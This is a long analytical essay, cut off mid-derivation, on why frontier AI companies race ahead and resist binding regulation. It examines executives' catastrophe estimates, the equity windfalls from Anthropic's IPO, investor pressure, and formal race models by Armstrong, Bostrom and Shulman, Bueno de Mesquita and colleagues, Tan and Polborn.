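# Why AI companies push for speed and resist regulation

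## What the AI industry does and what needs explaining

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also compete. OpenAI and others are openly working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A further stage, superintelligence, would be AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Several leaders of these companies say the technology could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. They have still built it quickly, and much of the industry has fought laws that would bind AI companies.

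The speed of AI development is easy to document. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that four years earlier AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the big AI developers. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) describes one week in early September 2026. On the Thursday, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. On the Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, OpenAI revealed that it already had a more powerful model, which had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems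 in mathematics.

The second behaviour is opposition to binding rules, meaning legal duties that a company cannot drop when they become inconvenient. That same month Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and prominent critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, in Massachusetts among other places. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI said at the time that it wanted mandatory safety requirements at the national level and would continue to support some state legislation. Opposing state audit proposals would be compatible with that position. A company may prefer one national rule to many state ones because it is simpler to follow, or because it expects the national one to be weaker or to arrive later.

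On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and a co-founder of Google DeepMind endorsed pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and other industry money continued to finance election campaigns against regulation. An explanation has to account for the firms that ask for restraint as well as those that fight it, including OpenAI, which has done both.

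### What executives have said about the risk

People in the industry use p(doom) to mean a person's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The exact wording of each estimate matters because, as Scribner noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

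The best-known figure is from Amodei, who put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent". The quotation appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone. It probably comes from an October 2023 podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which has a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios, which hosted the conference, reported the exchange in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Neither statement is an estimate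 of extinction, although writers often treat them that way. Shendruk, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent.

Other leaders have been vaguer or have attached conditions. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When an interviewer asked him in September 2026 whether the chance of extinction was 10 percent, he said he did not know how to make such an estimate but called the risk "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Google's Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind,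 answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" to a narrower question about extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. Musk, who has put the figure at around 20 percent, said in July 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic but is not an executive, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

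Shendruk objects that none of these figures is based on measurement. There is no agreed method and no past case to count from, so each number is "a hunch with a percent sign". She cites a 2022 forecasting exercise in which 169 experts on AI and forecasting estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Answers in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 percent, and the highest group median was 4.75 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, has called such estimates a wild guess.

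This criticism of the forecasts seems right, but it does little to remove the puzzle, because people act on their beliefs whether or not those beliefs are well founded. It doesn't explain why someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of disaster carries on. There would be no puzzle if the people making the forecasts didn't believe them, but the testimony on this conflicts. Shendruk suspects that somebody profits from the alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press and express fear in private. Zeteo reproduced the post in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon had heard these people talk and Shendruk had not, but one departing employee's recollection cannot establish what a whole group of executives believes.

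*Making Sense of the Death Race* compares the risk estimates with the standards of ordinary engineering. Structural engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over a bridge's first fifty years. A 10 percent risk is ten thousand times that, and it endangers far more people. But the comparison leaves out what happens if a developer declines to build. Declining to build a bridge removes the risk, whereas Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that if careful companies decline to build powerful AI, others will build it anyway, some of them under authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the danger depends on how people build and govern it. On that view, a developer can believe both that the risk is enormous and that its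 own participation lowers it. The argument for participating depends on the second belief, which may be false.

### Who is acting

The AI industry's behavior results from separate decisions by several groups. Employees decide whether to take a job and whether to stay. Executives decide what to train and when to release it, within limits set by the company's owners, contracts and cash. Investors decide whether to pay for the next round of computing power, and governments decide what the law allows. Each group has different options and different things to lose, so a good explanation of one group's choices may not explain another's.

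*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but reasons that the company will probably destroy the world with or without one more researcher, and that Google would do it if OpenAI closed. Staying changes the risk almost not at all and pays a salary of six or seven figures. This may well explain why the researcher stays, but it cannot explain OpenAI's speed, because the researcher's argument takes that speed as given.

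In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Its 1,386 signatories write that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If they are right, a company can go faster than a large part of its own staff would like. Pressure from rivals would then explain the company's conduct, but not why a particular engineer who could earn a good living elsewhere chose to work there.

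Governments have their own reasons. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026. That gives Washington a reason not to impose a halt, but it doesn't explain well why one Californian company hurries to release a model before another. Investors' reasons differ too, since a fund can own shares in several developers and need not care which one wins.

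### Rational and pathological

Arguments about the AI race often depend on whether the people in it are behaving rationally. Economists and decision theorists commonly call a person rational if they choose well given their own aims and beliefs, even if those aims are bad or those beliefs are false. An executive who cares only about wealth and sincerely thinks the danger is negligible may be rational in racing ahead and may still bring about a disaster.

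"Pathological" is harder to define, because people use it in at least three ways. It can describe a disordered personality, such as extreme narcissism or a lack of concern for others. It can also describe distorted beliefs, as when smokers doubt the evidence on lung cancer because they want to keep smoking. Or it can describe aims that harm the person who has them, as when someone wants to beat a rival more than they want to survive.

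A person can have one of these without the others. Most people who fool themselves about a risk have no personality disorder, and a ruthless narcissist may see the odds clearly. None of the three rules out being rational in the thin sense of choosing what serves one's own goals. A man who would rather win than live is rational in this sense when he enters a contest that will probably kill him. So a finding that AI executives are rational would not show that their conduct is safe or sane, and reckless conduct would not by itself be evidence of a disorder.

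### Three ideas from economics

An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a factory saves money by emptying its waste into a river, and the town downstream suffers the pollution. AI risk has the same structure on a very large scale. If a developer with 5,000 staff caused human extinction, its staff would be less than a millionth of the dead, while the company and its investors would have received the revenue up to that day. Externalities explain why a decision-maker might give too little weight to strangers, but they explain less about extinction than about pollution, because extinction would also kill the executive and the executive's children.

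An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Calling something an equilibrium does not imply that it is good. When everyone at a concert is standing, they would all see just as well if they all sat down, but anyone who sits down alone cannot see the stage.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game whose equilibrium is bad for both players. Suppose two AI developers each choose between racing and pacing, and the four possible outcomes are scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If only one races, it takes the market and scores 4, while the other scores 1. If both pace, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival paces and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both paced.

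Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied this model to the frontier developers: all might be safer if all slowed down, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. This result depends entirely on how developers score each outcome. A developer who thought that an unrestrained race would probably kill its own people might rank a joint slowdown above winning alone. It would then have no temptation to cheat, but it would still have difficulty trusting the other side. Finding out which scores developers really assign requires evidence about their beliefs, which the model does not provide.

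### Five explanations

The proposed explanations fall into five groups. The first is private gain, since the people who set the pace get money, power and status from speed, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. The second is competition, in which each developer would prefer a slower race but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The third is organisational momentum, the tendency of a company or technical system to stay on its course because of past investment, routines and commitments. The fourth is that developers sincerely believe, as they say, that the benefits justify the risk or that the world is safer with them in the lead. The fifth is pathological motives or ordinary error, such as overconfidence and growing used to danger.

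All five explanations can be true together. A founder may start a company out of sincere belief, raise money that obliges it to grow, find a rival six months behind, and come to regard a frightening number as normal. *Making Sense of the Death Race* combines several of the explanations. It allows the cynical account of money and rivalry "a grain of truth" but puts more weight on wishful thinking and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risk.

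The explanations lead to different expectations about how developers will behave. If competition is the main cause, developers should welcome a rule that binds all of them equally, and should slow down when their rivals do. If the main cause is private gain, they should resist even an equal rule when it cuts into profits. A company driven by momentum would stay on course even after its leaders changed their minds. A developer moved by sincere belief should change course when the evidence about the risk changes.

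## Pay, ownership and status as motives

Private gain is the simplest of the five explanations. It requires only that the personal rewards are large and that people, without being unusually greedy, weigh them against their personal risks, as they commonly do when choosing a job.

### Salaries and shares

Senior people at frontier developers get most of their money from shares rather than salaries. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had spent $2.75 million the year before on guarding Dario Amodei, more than four times his salary, so his salary was below about $690,000. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). The next day Amodei's stake was worth about $20 billion, equal to at least some 29,000 years of his salary.

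Anthropic also pays its staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, an average option was worth about $80, so someone who held 125,000 of them had a gain of about $10 million. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined value of the options and awards at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, an average of nearly $44 million each.

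That average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites outside estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million and that 600 had more than $100 million. These figures come from a model because the company doesn't publish what each employee owns.

Employees receive shares of this kind only after a period of service, which gives them a reason to stay. Their incentive to push for speed varies with the exercise price of their options. An engineer with options to buy at $2.91 would still be rich if the share price halved, so she has a strong reason to keep the company alive but a weaker one to hurry it. A recent recruit whose exercise price is close to the market price gains only if the share price keeps rising.

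### Prestige and being there

Money can't be the only motive, since good engineers can earn a comfortable living in many industries. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching site at the University of Texas, collects several remarks about motives. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. A senior employee at an AI start-up, who thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would end life as we know it, said that in the meantime he got "to have a nice house and car". The journalist Andrew Marantz thought that greed, denial or ambition might explain such a trade-off, and said that not building something is "no way to get into the history books". Musk has said that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try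 to be first.

These are anecdotes, and some are probably jokes. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely end the world but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" is weak evidence of what he wanted. Still, status may explain the hurry better than money does. A company that reached AGI two years later than planned could still make enormous profits, and its staff would be rich. But only one group can be first, and a researcher who wants to be present when AGI is built has a reason to want it built during her career.

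*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that people who doubt advanced AI is worth building rarely start or come to lead companies that build it. The people who do lead these companies are likely to see an enormous personal reward in continuing, even if continuing is dangerous for everyone else. Barnett gives no data for these claims, but they seem plausible, and they mean that a company can end up with leaders who favour speed even if money changed no one's mind.

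### What Anthropic's owners stood to gain

Anthropic's initial public offering put a public price on these rewards. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company and some existing shareholders initially sold a record $81.3 billion of shares, and that further sales through the underwriting banks brought the total to about $93.5 billion. It also estimates what the main owners held.

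| Owner | Approximate value of stake | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google together | $316 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Employees | $232 billion | Compton |
| The seven co-founders together | $142 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Iconiq, an investment firm that put in over $6 billion from 2025 | over $26 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Sound Ventures, an investment firm that put in $435 million | $7 billion | Cameron |

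Estimates of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading range from Cameron's $1.27 trillion to the Associated Press's $1.75 trillion, probably because some writers count options and other claims on future shares and some don't. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure for the day after the IPO, $1.1 trillion, is about eighteen times that. By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

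These fortunes depend on fast progress in AI, particularly in automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve its own successors. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Employees of frontier developers have asked governments to prepare to slow this same kind of research.

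Suppose that holding back a model for six months cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent. Each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. But all seven have pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to philanthropic causes, so a founder who keeps the pledge would personally lose $400 million and still have about $3.6 billion. The pledge isn't legally binding, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, but each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, which is probably enough to buy almost anything a person needs.

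Personal spending is a weak motive for the founders by now, though it may have been stronger earlier. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) showed that they were already very rich before the offering. They are more likely to care about control over the company and over tens of billions in charitable gifts. The financial motive is probably stronger for an employee with $2 million in shares and a mortgage.

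### Investors and compute suppliers

In one version of the self-interest argument, the founders' own motives hardly matter. Only the largest technology companies and investment funds can pay for the computing power needed to train a frontier model. They want a return, so they back the developers that look most likely to earn one. A developer that holds back a finished product for reasons of conscience looks like a bad investment, gets less computing power in the next round and drops out of the leading group. After a few rounds, the companies still at the frontier will be those that act like profit-seekers, whatever their founders hoped for.

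OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. Ethics Unwrapped attributes the change to the prospect of making millions or billions, although the need for capital would explain it equally well. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power but had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. He returned to OpenAI as chief executive within days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and Microsoft's computing power.

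In 2026, some of Anthropic's suppliers, lenders and owners are the same companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, part of which it pays only when Anthropic reaches agreed milestones. Any milestone tied to revenue would directly reward Anthropic for moving quickly.

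Anthropic's valuation also affects Amazon's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion, a figure that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* takes from Amazon's quarterly filing.

Anthropic will need these partners for a long time. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at that rate. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly or raising money.

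But the suppliers' power has limits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. The strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google can't vote to make Anthropic go faster. They could refuse to supply the next data centre, but that would damage a company in which they hold $316 billion of shares.

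Anthropic also has more cash than before. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, and Mowshowitz found that it already had $131 billion. The two sums cover less than a third of its computing commitments, but they should make it less dependent on any one backer for a while.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. Any such discount did not prevent a record offering.

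A frontier developer needs only to look profitable enough to raise its next round of funding, so the claim that none but profit-seekers survive is too strong. Developers have some room to spend on safety, especially where the work also makes products more reliable, but much less room to stop a training run while rivals continue.

### A $100 risk and 82,000 lives

Economists put a price on small risks by asking what people will pay to avoid them. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, though it isn't an amount for which anyone would agree to die.

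Suppose an AI researcher's work raises the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. If she values her own life at $10 million, avoiding the added risk to herself is worth $100 to her. If she cares only about herself, she should take the job if it is worth at least $100 more to her than her next best option. But across the world's 8.2 billion or so people, the added risk amounts to an expected loss of 82,000 lives. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $820 billion, of which she bears only $100.

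Her choice is rational in the narrow sense that it serves her own goals, but the result for everyone else is terrible. It can become bad for the researchers too. If 10,000 of them each add 1 in 100,000 to the risk, together they add 10 percentage points. On the same scale, that added risk costs each of them about $1 million, and each might gladly pay a large sum for the whole group to stop. But a researcher who quits alone removes only $100 of that cost.

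If she values nine relatives and friends as highly as herself, the cost rises only to $1,000. Caring even slightly about strangers makes a very large difference. If the job is worth an extra $1 million to her, she should turn it down once the danger to others matters to her as much as the same danger to 10,000 people she values like herself. Spread across 8.2 billion people, that means valuing each stranger's life at about one 820,000th of her own. Someone who would pay $5,000 to save a stranger values strangers about 400 times more than that.

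Self-interest alone is therefore unlikely to explain why researchers stay in their jobs. It would do so only if they were almost completely indifferent to other people, and there's no reason to think they are. Those who stay probably don't accept the numbers. They may believe that staying changes nothing or that their work reduces the danger, or they may never have done the calculation. Self-interest can still contribute by making these comfortable beliefs easier to hold.

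The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and the right number differs from person to person. It may be close to zero for a junior engineer whom the company could replace within a month, and negative for a good safety researcher. A chief executive could have a far larger effect. If one person's decisions added a percentage point to the risk, the expected loss would be 82 million lives, while the cost to that person, at $10 million a life, would be $100,000. The $10 million figure applies only to small risks, and a billionaire would probably pay more for his own safety. But even if he valued his life at $1 billion, the extra percentage point would cost him $10 million, a small fraction of what each Anthropic founder received from selling about 1.4 percent of his or her shares.

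The example also leaves out the good AI might do, including the longer lives some developers hope for. It doesn't count future generations either, and their loss would make the result much worse.

The standard remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. That couldn't work after an extinction, because there would be no court and nobody to compensate. After a smaller disaster, a company couldn't pay out more than it has. An accident that killed one person in 10,000 worldwide would kill 820,000 people, and at $10 million a life the damages would be $8.2 trillion, several times Anthropic's value. Anthropic warns investors that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm. It also warns them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (both quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1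 risk factors include human extinction*).

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote at length about the dangers to shareholders but said little about the dangers to everyone else. This is largely because a prospectus is meant to inform potential investors. The public has no comparable document describing the risks it is taking on.

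### People who gave up money or asked for a slowdown

Money can't be the whole explanation, because some people have given up shares over safety and some large shareholders have asked their own industry to slow down.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and employees receive their first shares after six. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and he said he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation. If he had stayed and kept quiet for two more months, he would have received shares shortly before the largest IPO on record. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he wasn't risking everything, although a public scare about AI could lower their value too.

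When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares he had already earned. Kelsey Piper reported on such agreements in Vox that May, and OpenAI then said it would not take back departing employees' shares.

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Mills, and that fame may have mattered to him. But if fame counts as the real motive whenever money can't, the self-interest account fits any behaviour and so explains nothing. The account fits the researchers who left Google over safety better. They had worked there for years and, as Mills notes, had presumably received their shares already, so they gave up less by leaving.

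Others have spoken out without leaving. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger replied about ten weeks before the offering, when an employee thinking only of the share price would have kept quiet.

The owners' call for a slowdown is harder to interpret. Amodei holds about 240 million shares, so a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's share price from its level just after the IPO would cost him roughly $200 million. Yet in September 2026 he and other leaders endorsed a slower pace, and Berkowitz described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost". Any sacrifice was still hypothetical at that point, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind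 call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in limiting themselves. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would accept the rest of the slowdown only if it applied across the industry. A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree, and a general slowdown might even help a leading company stay ahead.

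Signing a letter also has a low expected cost, as the arithmetic in the researcher's example shows. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter on pacing by the day it appeared. Suppose a slowdown would cost one of them $10 million in lost share value, and one more signature raises the probability of a slowdown by 1 in 100,000. The expected cost of signing is then $100, whereas an employee who resigns before receiving the shares is certain to lose the full amount.

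Employees can sincerely mean a statement that costs them little to sign, and a wholly selfish employee would have had little reason to spend even $100 on it. But signing requires much less concern for other people than giving up a fortune does when one person's departure may change nothing. That would explain why so many employees have signed and so few have left without their shares.

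## Competition between developers

A developer can want a slower race and still hurry, because if it slowed down alone, it would lose the lead and might do little to reduce the danger. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models in which companies or countries take large risks even though they all fear a catastrophe. The models differ on whether more competitors make things worse and whether a greater danger would make anyone slow down.

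### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

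A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that its AI becomes more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. It would have won 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

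s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, teams take full precautions. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Every team would be better off if they all took full precautions. But a team's precautions matter only if it wins. As more teams join, each team is less likely to win, but cutting precautions improves its chances of winning as much as before.

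Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, the danger of disaster falls when enmity between teams (e) is lower and when capability matters more relative to risk-taking (μ). They also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams that know neither team's capability take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, because taking more would give the second team a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. If the two are almost level, the leader takes almost no precautions.

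This result about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager made victory depend partly on luck. They found that revealing capabilities then leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, and harder if they learn they are close. AI companies publish test scores for their models and can see roughly where they stand, so the leaders may be competing harder because they know they are close.

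Adding teams to Armstrong's model nearly always raises the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, with μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) at 6 and e (the enmity between teams) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

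### Racing for something that isn't worth having

Armstrong's model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also considers the option of not building it. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

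They also identify a critical number of firms. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer firms than this. If there are more, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, but all the firms still race.

A firm can do better by joining the race to AGI even when every firm expects to lose from the race. As a made-up example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if it goes well, every firm loses 100 if it ends in doom, and the chance of doom is 15 percent. The winner's expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. Now suppose four firms are already racing and a fifth is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, it still faces the 15 percent chance of doom, so its expected payoff is −15. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, its expected payoff rises to −15 +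 0.2 × 8.5 = −13.3.

Wioletta Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning holds only if joining adds little to the danger. If the fifth firm's entry raised the chance of doom from 15 percent to 17 percent, its expected payoff from joining would be about −15.3, so it should stay out. A firm that thinks it makes no difference to the danger will therefore race in situations where a firm that recognised its own contribution would not. A leading developer has less reason than a small newcomer to think it makes no difference, because the other firms are partly racing to catch up with it.

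### When the size of the disaster drops out

It seems natural to expect that a terrible enough disaster would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Tan's players are two states, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Let V be the value of AGI, q the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe. If the side that comes second gets no benefit, the expected payoffs are:

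Moving first: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Moving second: −(1 − q)D

The loss from catastrophe, D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state subtracts one from the other, leaving qV − I. Moving first is therefore better whenever AGI's expected value, qV, exceeds the cost of deploying it, I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose V is 100, q is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The expected payoff is then −130 for moving first and −200 for moving second. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, but moving first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy AGI at an expected loss the "suicide region". With D at 1,000, it covers every value of AGI between 12.5 and 262.5. With D at 2,000, it extends to 512.5, because the larger loss gives more deployments a negative expected payoff without deterring any of them.

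The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on what a state gets by waiting. Tan assumes that if one side doesn't deploy AGI, the other will, with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed it, both would get 0, which is far better than −130. Tan defends the assumption by describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan also reports a different result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can still choose whether to start. There, both sides can hold back if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The size of the disaster is therefore irrelevant to the decision only if each side believes it can no longer influence the other.

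A state has a stronger incentive to move first if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, its payoff from moving second falls to −300 and the advantage of moving first grows from 70 to 170. D no longer cancels out, so a larger disaster gives the state a stronger reason to hurry. The same reasoning would apply to a company that fears AI more than its rivals do and trusts itself more than it trusts them.

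Sharing the benefits weakens the incentive to move first. If the side that came second received 45 percent of AGI's value, a side would gain by moving first only if AGI were worth more than 125, so neither would gain at a value of 100. If the two sides shared the benefits equally, neither would gain by moving first at any value.

### Why the most reckless player sets the level

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) considers players who differ in how much risk they are willing to take. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology both stronger and more dangerous. If any player's looseness reaches an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

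If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all players, where α measures how decisive an advantage in x is. When α is close to 0, everyone has nearly the same chance, and when α is very large, the player with the highest x almost always wins.

A catastrophe has a payoff of −1, surviving without the prize 0, and winning π, which differs between players. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept a gamble between winning and catastrophe only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 9 percent. Polborn illustrates the scale with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who feared that a nuclear explosion might set off the oceans. Compton first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which corresponds to a π of zero. He later agreed to go ahead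 if the risk was below about three in a million.

A player who is more careful than the loosest one can improve his chance of winning by relaxing his restrictions a little. This doesn't change the danger, because the loosest player already determines it. He therefore keeps relaxing his restrictions until he has caught up. Everyone else reasons the same way, so in equilibrium all players choose the same x, however much their attitudes to risk differ.

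Now suppose all the players are equally strict. Nobody gains by becoming stricter alone, since the others would keep the danger where it is. A player might gain by becoming looser. This would add the same danger and the same chance of winning whichever player did it, but the extra chance is worth most to the player with the highest π, so if that player wouldn't gain, nobody would. That player's valuation alone therefore determines which shared levels of strictness can last, however cautious the others are.

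The condition for him to hold back comes from comparing a small gain with a small loss. Suppose he loosens his restrictions by 1 percent:

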